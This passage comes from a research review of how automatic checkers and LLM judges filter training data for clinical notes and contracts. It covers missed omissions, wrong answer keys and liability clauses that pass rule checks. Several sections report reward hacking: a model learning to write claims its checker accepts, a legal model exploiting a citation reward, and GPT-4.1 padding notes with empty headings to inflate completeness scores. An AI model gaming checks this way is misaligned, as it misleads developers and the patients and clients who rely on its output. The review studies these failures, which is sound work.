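Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model, which could make faulty rewards look less harmful than they are. In one of these studies, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

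MATH-500 may have been in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and some attribute the gains to the training algorithm or the strength of the model.

This doubt applies most directly to the finding that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated reversed rewards on MATH-500. Egashira and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems and also tested OLMo, so memorised answers can't explain their plateaus and collapses. In Chaudhry's experiment, which also used newly generated problems, a random reward lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7% in a single run. J was zero in that run, so the simplified model predicts no systematic change, but in practice an uninformative reward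 can still damage a language model.

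## What goes wrong when the outputs are clinical notes?

Developers can't test a clinical note the way they can run a program or look up the answer to a sum, so most checkers compare the note with its source, either a transcript of the consultation or the patient's record. This comparison finds many statements that the source doesn't support, but its main weakness is that it misses most of the facts the note leaves out. Telling the checker to look for omissions helps surprisingly little.

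A good note has at least four properties, and an automatic check can test each of them only in part.

| Property | What a checker can do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | Compare each statement with the transcript or record | A genuine quotation that supports a different conclusion |
| Nothing important missing | Look for each item on a list of facts | Any fact that isn't on the list |
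| Uncertainty preserved | Compare "may be" in the source with "is" in the note | A guess that the judge accepts as support for a firm diagnosis |
| Facts in the right section | Find the headings and assess what is under each | A misplaced fact, if the check covers only the note as a whole |

A transcript also can't show whether the diagnosis was right, or what the doctor saw but never mentioned.

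Developers choose which properties to test according to what the notes are for. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (Lehmann and Werthebach, 2026) describes 1,150 German discharge letters generated to test and train software that removes personal details. Lehmann and Werthebach discarded 131 letters with broken placeholders or possible leaks of personal details. They did not aim for deep clinical validity, because removing personal details doesn't require it. Anyone who reused the other 1,019 letters to train a model to write notes would be using letters whose medical content the filter never tested.

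### A missing allergy

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that she cut her hand three days ago and that the skin around the cut has turned red. She mentions that penicillin once made her lips swell. The doctor measures 4 cm of redness and thinks it may be an early skin infection. He prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, for seven days and asks her to come back in two. A model writes this note:

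> Cut to hand three days ago, now with 4 cm of surrounding redness. Possible early skin infection. Clarithromycin for seven days. Review in two days.

A support checker splits the note into five claims: the cut, the redness, the possible infection, the prescription and the review. The transcript supports all five, so the note passes with a perfect score. The note also preserves the doctor's uncertainty. But if the redness has spread by the time of the review, a second doctor who relies on this note may prescribe a penicillin.

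Suppose another draft contains the same five claims, records the allergy, and adds that the patient has no fever, which nobody discussed. The checker rejects this draft because one of its seven claims is unsupported. The rejected draft is the safer of the two, and an editor could fix it by deleting a few words, but RFT would train the model only on the draft that omits the allergy. Omitting a fact cannot create an unsupported claim, which is why the filter in the earlier arithmetic favoured terse drafts over full ones.

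### Reference notes with gaps of their own

One possible remedy is to compare each draft with the clinician's own note from the same consultation, but these notes can also be incomplete or wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 such notes from two public collections against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Others were errors or left out the doctor's uncertainty, as when a guess that a patient had a bruise became a definite diagnosis.

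The audit was strict, since a concise note can properly leave out much of what people said. But a checker that used these notes as its reference would treat every omitted fact as unnecessary, including the important ones. Fox and colleagues graded a third of the discrepancies in the first collection as critical.

Omissions are also common in the notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. In three human audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

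### Eight judges tested on omissions

To measure whether LLM judges detect omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes in which a known fact was missing. They had language models list the facts in each transcript, used the list to correct the reference note, and then made a copy of the corrected note with a single error. In the benchmark's 500 pairs of notes, the error is an omission in 298 and an added or altered statement in 202.

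Removing a fact from a note was difficult because about a third of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models approved only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The eight judges used the same GPT-family model. Each checked either support alone or both support and completeness, gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and judged each note either once or eight times. Fox and colleagues measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the correct one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of the eight designs.

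| What the judge checks | Answer | Added or altered statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no, once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no, once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Support | Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Support and completeness | Score, eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Across all eight designs, discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered statements and from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The omission results are poor even though hospitals face a harder test, in which they have no corrected copy of the note. On single notes, the judge in the last row flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes/no version flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

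Fox's contact address is at the company Composo, and the study also tested a judge that the team uses in its production evaluations. That judge did no better, with 0.52 on omissions and 0.89 on added or altered statements.

The results on single notes depend partly on the model. A Gemini-family judge with the same completeness prompt flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of complete ones, although it too was much better at detecting added or altered statements. The GPT-family judges also answered without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues gave one of them a large reasoning budget, its discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of pairs, but its discrimination on added or altered statements also rose, so the gap remained.

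Human reviewers may not have this asymmetry. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught omissions and false statements at similar rates. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Listing the facts first

A judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, but an omission leaves no text in the note to check. To answer "is anything missing?", the judge has to work out what should be there and search for all of it in one step. Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording, the answer format and the number of votes, and had an optimiser rewrite the prompt. None of these changes made the judge usable on single notes under its original settings.

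Their more successful method splits the task into four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. An audit removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the others by severity.
3. A judge decides whether each remaining fact is present in the note.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

In the allergy example, the list would include "penicillin caused lip swelling". The judge would look for that fact, fail to find it and flag the note.

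The list alone accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On the smaller set of pairs, an ordinary judge's discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the audited list but still returned one overall score. Requiring a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised discrimination to 0.79.

How the system combines these verdicts also affects how many omissions it catches. The average note has about 38 facts on its list, so one missing fact barely changes the share present. That share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. When Fox and colleagues flagged notes by this share, they caught 7.6% of the omissions while flagging 2.1% of complete notes. The rule about critical facts used the same verdicts and caught 20.6% at the same false-reject rate.

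On the full benchmark, this rule caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A second method does the listing and checking in a single prompt, written by the optimiser, and works only with a large reasoning budget. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it returns only a score, while the longer method names the missing fact.

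For RFT, the important measure is how many accepted notes still have an omission. The last column below is calculated from Fox and colleagues' rates, assuming that half of the model's drafts have an omission.

| Checker | Notes with an omission rejected | Complete notes rejected | Accepted notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% | 50% |
| One judge, yes/no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 46% |
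| Fact list, any critical fact absent | 24.6% | 2.7% | 44% |
| Fact list within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 40% |
| Fact list, any critical or supporting fact absent | 59.0% | 35.7% | 39% |

Even the best of these filters lowers the share only from 50% to 39%. The last rule would be impractical in a hospital because it flags more than a third of complete notes. In RFT, a developer can sample more drafts to replace the rejected ones, so the false rejects may be acceptable if they are unrelated to any feature of the notes. But the rule improves on the single prompt by only one point.

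Unlike a hospital, a developer using RFT has several drafts of the same note and can keep the best, which makes paired discrimination a more relevant measure. The fact list clearly beats an ordinary judge on this measure, but two real drafts will differ in more than one fact, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. The fact list also gives little protection against invented statements, because they don't reduce the number of required facts present. Ranking by that number gave a discrimination of only 0.66 on pairs with added or altered statements, so a developer would also need a support check.

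### Repeated facts and real notes

Both methods fail when a fact deleted from one section still appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose somebody deletes the penicillin entry under "Allergies", but the plan still gives the allergy as the reason for choosing clarithromycin. A check of the whole note finds the allergy there and passes the note. Of 57 notes that fully restated the deleted fact elsewhere, the rule about critical facts flagged none. The single prompt flagged four, about the same rate at which it flags complete notes.

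These omissions lose the least information, so passing the note isn't always a mistake. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked only under "Allergies" would miss it. Fox and colleagues propose checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

The fact-list method also resembles the way the researchers built the benchmark, which could inflate its results. But they report that a simpler fact-list recipe with different prompts discriminated about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-list method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the fact-list method every time. That physician was a co-author, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that the benchmark's missing facts amount to documentation failures.

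The error rates changed considerably on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The rule about critical facts flagged 51.7% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those with no confirmed error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the notes with no confirmed error probably had omissions too, so the second figure in each pair is an upper limit on false rejects. With a new threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2% and 5.2%. A developer therefore can't set a threshold on artificial notes and assume it will work on a model's own drafts.

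Training a dedicated checker has a similar difficulty. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, trained a reward model to score each sentence of a note. They added separate scores for the completeness of each medical problem and of the whole note, so that the model wouldn't favour short, incomplete notes. It picked the error-free note over versions with planted errors in 98.8% of cases. But it picked physicians' favourite of three model-written notes only 56.2% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The flawed notes in its training data averaged nearly five planted errors each. If those in the test were similar, the 98.8% result is weak evidence that the reward model would notice one missing allergy.

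### When a completeness rule rejects the references

A developer could require each note to contain nearly all the facts in the transcript. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) did this at the health-services company Optum in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, using synthetic dialogues between doctors and patients. To pass their LLM judge, a note had to contain at least 90% of the key facts, meet minimum scores for accuracy and structure, and include no critical invented claims.

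They then ran the same checks on the 250 reference notes in their test set. Almost all passed the accuracy and structure checks, but 66% failed the completeness check, because the average reference contained 82.5% of the facts on the judge's list. Only 32.4% of the references passed every check.

These are false rejects only if the references are good notes, and no clinician graded them. The judge found critical unsupported claims in nine of the references, including a drug that does not appear in the dialogue. But if the references show roughly how much detail a note should have, the 90% rule rejects most notes of the right length. RFT with this rule would train a model on the longest and most exhaustive drafts.

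Fatehi and colleagues did not use RFT, but they saw the same pressure when a small model revised its rejected notes. The judge's completeness score rose for 176 of the 183 revised notes, with an average gain of 17 points across all 183, but wording overlap with the reference note fell for 165. The references were more selective than the judge's list, so adding facts from the list made the notes less like the references.

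GPT-4.1, the larger model in the study, added an average of 3.4 entries per note such as "Past Medical History: Not documented", which contained no facts about the patient but counted toward its completeness score. Such an entry can be useful because it shows that the subject didn't come up. But a model trained on notes that pass this way could learn to treat empty headings as information.

The small model's main weakness was putting correct facts in the wrong section. Problems with structure contributed to 56% of its rejections, while factual errors contributed to 5%. Allowing up to four revisions raised its completeness score by nearly 13 points, but its structure score fell from 0.80 to 0.78. In early versions of the system, fixing an omission in one section sometimes led the model to copy the plan word for word into the assessment.

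### Genuine quotations for the wrong finding

Some checkers require the model to quote the source for each claim. This prevents invented evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence is relevant. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a system that decides whether clinical notes document six possible symptoms of bowel cancer or a family history of the disease.

In one case, the system reported that a patient had abdominal pain and cited a passage about bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The passage described rectal bleeding, but a check for matching text would have accepted it because it was quoted accurately from the note.

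VERGE first checks whether the quoted text appears in the note, then uses an LLM judge to assess whether the quotation supports the finding. It flagged 367 of 4,033 claims for correction. For 222 of these, the judge found that the quotation did not clinically support the finding, while at most 67 had weak, missing or untraceable quotations. Most of the rest were negative claims that overlooked evidence in the note. The judge's 222 verdicts are not confirmed errors, and VERGE kept its original answer for most of the claims it flagged.

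The corrections improved agreement with a clinician's labels. The share of reported findings that were right rose from 76% to 85%, while the share of real findings that the system caught stayed at about 70%. One clinician supplied all the labels, so the study doesn't measure how often clinicians would disagree with each other. The system extracted findings from notes rather than writing them, but a filter that only matched quotations would miss the same kind of error when a model writes a note and cites its source.

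### Wrong answers to a clinical calculation

Answer keys for clinical tasks can be wrong even when the answers are numbers, which look easier to check. MedCalc-Bench asks models to read a patient's case and calculate a medical score, such as a risk of bleeding. GPT-4 extracted the facts for the answer key, and short programs then calculated the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues recalculated the answers with a newer model that could search for the scoring rules and run code. Their paper, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), estimates that at least 27% of the original test answers are wrong or impossible to calculate from the case.

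Some errors came from misread facts, as when GPT-4 apparently confused albumin with haemoglobin. Others came from the programs, one of which counted the same feature twice in the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. Some questions also had no sensible answer, including one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient with low blood sugar.

A separate audit, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026), fixed more than 20 errors in the calculator code, including a formula that multiplied where it should have divided. These medical formulas are exact, but a checker that implements them incorrectly is still unreliable.

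Ye and colleagues then tested how the wrong answers affect training. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions. One copy earned rewards for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Correcting only the training answers raised accuracy on 887 test questions by 8.7 points, to 71.4%.

The researchers graded this test with their own recalculated answers, which favours the model trained on answers from the same process. On 50 questions that physicians had answered, the gap was 13.5 points. The researchers had chosen these questions from those where the old and new answers differed most, so the larger gap doesn't represent the whole benchmark. But it shows that the benefit wasn't just agreement with the newer model.

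The experiment used reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may differ in rejection-sampled fine-tuning. Faulty answers in the key would still distort the accepted data. For example, when a question has no valid answer, the filter would reject an output that declined to calculate one.

### Training on summaries that a checker prefers

The closest evidence on training a model to write notes comes from *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026). Its method, VERI-DPO, trains a model to summarise a patient's hospital stay. It generates eight summaries from each set of excerpts from the record, and a checker labels every claim as supported, contradicted (labelled "Not Supported" in the paper) or not addressed by the record. It then pairs a summary the checker rates highly with one it rates poorly,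 and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-rated one.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model only to imitate the preferred summaries, and tried choosing the best of eight summaries without training. The table shows the percentage of claims that each judge labelled as contradicted. GPT-4o was not used in training.

| Method | Training checker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.7% | 11.6% |
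| Imitating preferred summaries | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Choosing the best of eight | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| VERI-DPO | 1.9% | 6.4% |

VERI-DPO removed about 82% of the contradicted claims according to its own checker, but only 45% according to GPT-4o. One explanation is that the model partly learned to write claims that the checker tends to accept, whether or not they are true. The checker's errors made this possible. On development data, only about 29% of its most confident warnings were correct, and they caught about 18% of contradicted claims.

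The gap can't show how much of the improvement was false, because the judges used different evidence. The training checker searched the patient's record for each claim, while GPT-4o saw only the excerpts given to the model. Their standards also differ. On summaries for 1,000 other patients, the training checker labelled 1.9% of the original model's claims contradicted, while GPT-4o labelled 11.2% contradicted. VERI-DPO lowered both figures by about one point, which is about half of the training checker's original rate but less than a tenth of GPT-4o's.

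A human comparison gives better evidence that the summaries improved. Two researchers in medical text generation, neither of them a practising clinician, compared 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which model had written them. Of their 100 judgments on factual accuracy, 56 favoured VERI-DPO and 18 favoured the original model. On whether the summary preserved medically important information, 47 favoured VERI-DPO and 20 favoured the original.

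The method included rules to stop the model from improving its score by writing less. Paired summaries had to contain similar numbers of claims, and the scoring penalised repetition. Without these controls, the preferred summaries had about 1.6 fewer claims than the rejected ones. Models trained on these pairs scored almost as well on the training checker (1.6% of claims contradicted, against 1.3% with the controls), but GPT-4o found more contradicted claims (8.6% against 7.4%) and fewer supported ones. Their summaries also contained about five times as much repetition.

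VERI-DPO's main result comes from preference training, so its model trained only to imitate preferred summaries is a closer match to RFT. The preferred summaries in the training data averaged 0.5 claims that the checker labelled contradicted, compared with 4.8 in the rejected ones. After training, the model averaged 1.9 such claims per summary, which is much closer to the original model's 2.0 than to the 0.5 in the preferred summaries. Filtering can therefore produce much cleaner data without producing a much better model, at least after one pass.

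None of the studies covered here measures omissions in clinical notes before and after RFT. Liu and colleagues counted claims, but a summary can gain supported claims and still leave out an allergy. Their reviewers judged whether important information was missing, but only for VERI-DPO and the original model. Fox and colleagues measured omissions directly but did not train a note-writing model. We can reasonably expect a support filter to let omissions into the training data, but we don't yet know whether the trained model then omits more than it did before.

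## What goes wrong when the outputs concern contracts?

When a model answers questions about a contract, extracts its terms or quotes passages from it, a checker can compare the output with the contract or with a recorded answer. The checker has much less to compare against when the model drafts a contract. Rules can confirm that a draft has the required parts, but one phrase can reverse the effect of a clause without removing any required part.

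### What a rule can test

| Output | What a rule can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a question | Whether it matches the recorded verdict | A right verdict based on the wrong passage |
| Quotation | Whether it appears in the contract | An irrelevant passage, or a rule quoted without its exception |
| Extracted term | Whether it has the right format and appears in the text | A date taken from the wrong clause |
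| Contents of a draft | Whether the required clauses and amounts are there | A clause that another clause cancels |
| Wording of a draft | Whether defined terms match and cross-references work | A definition that is consistent but far too broad |

Some tools also check whether the parts of a contract fit together. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) describes one for agreements to sell a company. It uses a logic solver to find obligations that can't all hold. In one example, the steps of a warranty claim can run until day 84, but another clause bars warranty claims after day 70. Someone must first translate the contract into structured blocks, which the researchers did by hand. A consistent contract can also still be a bad deal for the client.

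Checks on legal citations have similar limits. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) found that every case name they extracted from a legal model's answers passed a check of its form, but this check doesn't show whether the case exists. Confirming that a source exists isn't enough either. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded a model for citing authentic statutes. The model learned to exploit this reward, and another training method earned less of the reward but did better on the legal task.

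### A liability cap that caps almost nothing

Suppose a software supplier asks a model to draft a clause that limits what the supplier might owe a customer. The model writes:

> "Fees" means the amount the Customer paid under this Agreement in the twelve months before the claim.
>
> 9.1 The Supplier's total liability shall not exceed the Fees.
>
> 9.2 The Supplier is not liable for indirect loss.
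>
> 9.3 Clauses 9.1 and 9.2 do not apply to fraud, death, personal injury or any breach of this Agreement.

A rule-based checker checks for a cap, an amount, a period, an exclusion of indirect loss, and exceptions for fraud and personal injury. The draft passes because it contains all of these, its cross-references point to real clauses, and its defined terms match, assuming the rest of the contract defines "Supplier", "Customer" and "Agreement".

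The last five words are the problem. Suppose the customer paid 100,000 dollars in the past year and a faulty update costs it 2 million. Clause 9.1 seems to limit the supplier's liability to 100,000. But supplying a faulty update breaches the agreement, so clause 9.3 removes the cap and the supplier could owe the full 2 million. The cap still covers claims that don't involve a breach, but a customer will rarely have such a claim.

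Another draft might omit those five words but write "fees" once without a capital letter. The rule on defined terms would reject it, and RFT would train the model only on the clause that fails to protect the supplier. A developer could add a rule against the phrase "any breach", but the next draft might use "any failure to provide the Services as described", which has much the same effect.

Rules about required elements are still useful. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) cites a court case in which a contract's lack of a waiver of consequential damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract fee. A checker with a list of required clauses could have caught the omission. In an example from *RCBSF* (2026), which describes a system for revising contracts, an automatic audit rejects a liability clause because it has no cap,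 then accepts a version that limits liability to twelve months' fees. A check that looked only for a cap would also accept the invented clause.

A capable LLM judge would probably notice the problem in clause 9.3, because the cap and the exception are next to each other. Such conflicts are harder to notice when the two provisions are many pages apart. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) planted 16 conflicts between distant sections of four long documents. One of the documents was a licence agreement in which an uncapped exception for data breaches defeated a cap in another section. Nine of the ten model configurations missed 21% to 38% of the conflicts when they read the whole document, and the tenth missed 96%.

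Fukui then divided each document among five copies of the same model and combined their reviews into one report. The reports missed 74% to 100% of the conflicts. The section labels in this test didn't match the documents, but after Fukui corrected them for two documents, one model's detection rate still fell from 87.5% to 15.0% when the documents were divided. A judge that checks a long contract clause by clause would therefore miss conflicts that it would mostly catch if it read the whole contract.

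Judges can also misread rules with layered exceptions, such as "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested this in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) at Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine as an alternative. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged 7 of 68 cases under an invented spacecraft statute. It was wrong again on all ten further attempts at each of the seven, so a vote among repeated verdicts would not have helped. A prompt that warned about exceptions reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrong acceptances.

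By April, the error rate on these cases had fallen to 1.5% under the same model name. Newer models may therefore make few such mistakes. But the change came without notice, so a developer who filters data over several months may finish with a different checker than they started with.

### Right verdicts from the wrong passages

Firms often record a reviewer's verdict on a document but not the passages it was based on. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues at PwC tested how well a model can learn to cite evidence when only the verdicts are available for training (*Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, 2026). One of their two methods was RFT.

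The researchers used ContractNLI, a public collection of non-disclosure agreements. It pairs every agreement with the same 17 statements and records whether the agreement supports each statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Where an agreement supports or contradicts a statement, human annotators also marked the passages that justify the verdict. The researchers kept these passages out of filtering and training so that they could use them as an outside measure.

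The first gate compares an attempt's verdict with the record. Two models each made one attempt at all 7,191 training rows, each of which is one statement about one agreement. The small model, which the researchers later trained, has 9 billion parameters, and the large one has 31 billion. When its first attempt at a row failed, the small model made 32 more attempts and the large model made 8 more. At least one attempt passed on 6,938 rows (96.5%), and the other 253 rows dropped out.

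For each row, the second gate scores the quotations in every accepted attempt and keeps the attempt with the highest average. A quotation gets 3 points if it appears word for word in the agreement, 2 if it matches apart from small differences in spacing and punctuation, 1 if at least 60% of its main words appear in one stretch, and 0 otherwise. Ties usually go to the small model. The best attempts tied on 70.6% of rows, and the score decided the choice on only 21.8%. Like *RAFT*, this gate has no minimum score, so poor quotations can still enter the training data.

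Nayakanti and colleagues then compared the chosen examples with the human evidence on the 4,303 rows that had both. If they took the first accepted attempt, 17.0% of the examples cited no correct passage. With the second gate, the share was 10.0%. Choosing with the human evidence in view would have left 8.9%, because on those rows every accepted attempt had the right verdict but cited no correct passage. The second gate could therefore have improved only slightly, and reducing the share much further would have required better attempts.

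Requiring only one correct cited passage is also lenient. The chosen examples cited just 57% of the passages annotators had marked, and an omitted passage may contain an important exception.

Many attempts pass with bad evidence for the same reason that right answers with wrong reasoning pass in mathematics, but a lucky match is easier here because there are only three possible verdicts. On the test data, a lookup table that used the statement but not the agreement matched the recorded verdict 65.9% of the time. Repeated sampling makes a match easier still. If a model gives the recorded verdict on only 10% of its attempts, for good reasons or bad, at least one of 32 attempts will match 97% of the time. In the experiment, the small model's extra attempts produced a match on 1,248 of the 1,584 rows it had first got wrong. Attempts from this second stage supplied about 18% of the training examples.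 They probably had worse evidence than the rest, as accepted outputs on hard prompts tend to, but the audit pools all the rows, so it can't confirm this.

### Why bare verdicts taught the model as much about evidence

In the second, much simpler method, the researchers fine-tuned the same small model to output the recorded verdict, with no reasoning or quotations. They then asked all the models for both a verdict and quotations on 2,091 rows from 123 new agreements. Evidence F1 combines the share of cited passages that annotators had marked and the share of marked passages that the model cited. The table's last row counts answers in which every quotation appears word for word in the agreement.

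| Measure | Untrained | RFT | Bare verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 0.747 | 0.797 | 0.896 |
| Evidence F1 | 0.493 | 0.556 | 0.564 |
| All quotations verbatim | 59.7% | 70.1% | 72.9% |

The model's quotations improved as much after training on verdicts alone, with no quotations in the training data, as they did after RFT. One reason is that the model could already find evidence. Before training, it cited something on 96.5% of the rows with marked evidence, and annotators had marked 83% of the passages it cited. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that training then improved the evidence by improving the verdicts, because a model cites nothing when it wrongly concludes that an agreement doesn't address a subject.

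Better verdicts can explain only part of the gain in passages found. On the 1,188 rows with marked evidence, training on bare verdicts produced about 36 more correct verdicts. Rows average two marked passages each, so those 36 rows contain about 70, but the model found 154 more passages than before. It also cited something on slightly fewer rows (93.4%). It must therefore have become better at choosing or copying passages. It is unclear why training on verdicts alone had this effect.

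After RFT, the model gave the right verdict on nine fewer of these rows but found 143 more marked passages, which suggests that it learned from the quotations in its examples. Its overall accuracy rose only because it got better at recognising when an agreement doesn't mention something.

The data also help explain why RFT was so much less accurate. The small model's own first attempts made up 63% of the RFT examples, so much of the training repeated verdicts it already got right. The bare verdicts gave the model the recorded answer to every question, including those on the 253 rows that RFT lost. Most of these rows concerned three of the 17 statements. The model trained on bare verdicts led by 21 points on those three and by 8 on the other 14. RFT's longer answers were also harder to process, and 39 of them had no readable verdict, which accounts for about 1.4 of the 9.9 points between the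 methods.

A bare verdict has no reasoning or quotation that could be wrong, so it can mislead the model only if the record is wrong. Training on bare verdicts is therefore an attractive alternative to RFT when the record already contains the answer. It doesn't help with drafting, where the required output is the contract itself.

The experiment can't show which method is better for evidence, because the difference in F1 was 0.009 and its 95% interval, from −0.011 to 0.028, includes zero. That interval reflects the choice of test rows but not chance differences between training runs, because the researchers trained each model with a single random seed. Training RFT for a second pass over the data gave almost identical results. They tested one small model on one collection, and the model may have seen some of it before, because the collection and its evidence labels have been public since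 2021. The audit shows that the second gate improved the training data, but the researchers didn't train a model on examples chosen without that gate, so we don't know whether it improved the model.

Verdict accuracy was also only weakly related to evidence F1 across models. GPT-5.2 had a verdict accuracy of 0.808 but an evidence F1 of 0.493, the same as the untrained small model's. The 31-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower verdict accuracy, 0.786, but the best evidence F1, 0.625. Verdict accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model when a developer needs citations that a lawyer can check.

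### Extracting terms from contracts

In *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues at Onit, a legal software company, trained a model to extract 26 kinds of information from contracts, such as the parties, the end date and the limits on liability. A leading model wrote the training labels, and a panel of LLM judges filtered them for answer quality and valid quotations. The researchers also used approximate matching to check the quotations against the contracts. The final training set had 89,517 labels. Because a stronger model wrote the labels, this isn't strictly rejection-sampled fine-tuning.

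Unlike many such studies, this one used a strong outside measure. At least two lawyers annotated each of 24 test contracts, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. The trained model had an F1 of 0.842, compared with 0.820 for the best of five leading commercial models. It also had the highest precision, meaning the smallest share of its extracted answers was wrong.

The result shows that labels filtered by automatic checkers can train a useful extraction model, but not how much the filter contributed, because the researchers tested neither the original model nor one trained on unfiltered labels. With 508 labels in the test and no confidence intervals, the lead of 0.022 could also be due to chance.

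Two features of the study could hide blind spots. The researchers used only contracts in which a preliminary automatic pass had found at least 22 of the 26 kinds of information. This excludes short agreements that lack many of these terms and contracts with unusual wording that the pass couldn't read. The scoring is also lenient for long clauses, because an answer counts as correct if it overlaps with the passage the lawyers marked. If they had marked clauses 9.1 to 9.3 of the invented contract as the limit on liability, a model that extracted only the cap would be scored as correct. A separate field covers exclusions from liability, but the model fills it by choosing from a fixed list, which probably can't express how far an exclusion reaches.

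### Drafting to a list of terms

Drafting is harder to evaluate, because lawyers can write many contracts that serve the same purpose. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes an open-weight model for Japanese law and tests it on drafting and reviewing contracts. For drafting, the model receives a term sheet, which lists the main points of a deal, and writes the whole contract. An LLM judge checks whether the contract implements each row of the term sheet consistently. For review, the model receives one clause from the other side and must list the risks to its client, suggest points to negotiate and rewrite the clause. The judge counts how many expected points the review covers, out of three to six drawn from official commentary on government model contracts.

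Shin's training data included rejection-sampled fine-tuning examples. The model answered past bar-exam questions, and Shin kept 150 answers that matched the official key. Shin added 91 contract reviews that the model had written while it could see the official commentary. An earlier set of reviews was unusable because 229 of 300 revealed that the model had seen the commentary.

To build better review data, Shin then had the model plant one-sided problems, such as uncapped liability for one party, in sound clauses. The model reviewed each altered clause using a private note listing the points a good review should make, and Shin kept 373 reviews that covered every point. A second round with more types of problem produced 557 reviews. The table shows the scores on six new drafting tasks and 93 new review tasks.

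| Model | Drafting | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.816 | 0.240 |
| Exam answers and 91 reviews | 0.769 | 0.220 |
| The same data plus 373 reviews of planted problems | 0.810 | 0.242 |
| Released model, with 557 reviews | 0.829 | 0.240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (also the judge) | 0.978 | 0.475 |

The model implements most of the terms it receives but misses most of the points in the commentary. For example, when it reviewed a clause in a trademark licence, it listed general concerns such as missing royalties but missed the main risk, that misuse by the licensee can let anybody demand cancellation of the trademark.

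The two scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't show how many drafts contain serious errors. Even the judge's own model covered less than half of the expected review points. But a drafting score based on a term sheet mainly measures whether the draft includes the requested terms, so it may not change if the model adds a harmful provision that doesn't affect those terms.

The planted problems test filtered review data more directly. Every accepted review covered all the points on the checker's list, yet training on these reviews didn't help the model find the points in the official commentary. According to Shin, this is because the planted problems differed from those in the commentary, which emphasises effects on startups, such as obstacles to selling the company later. This can't fully explain the result, because the second round included startup problems and didn't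 raise the review score either. The model may lack the legal knowledge that these reviews require, which filtering its own outputs can't supply.

The review score counts expected points but doesn't penalise false ones, so a review could include several invented risks without losing marks. Claude Opus 5.5 extracted the expected points from the commentary, graded the answers and served as the reference model, so its own score may be inflated.

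### When the training checker also marks the test

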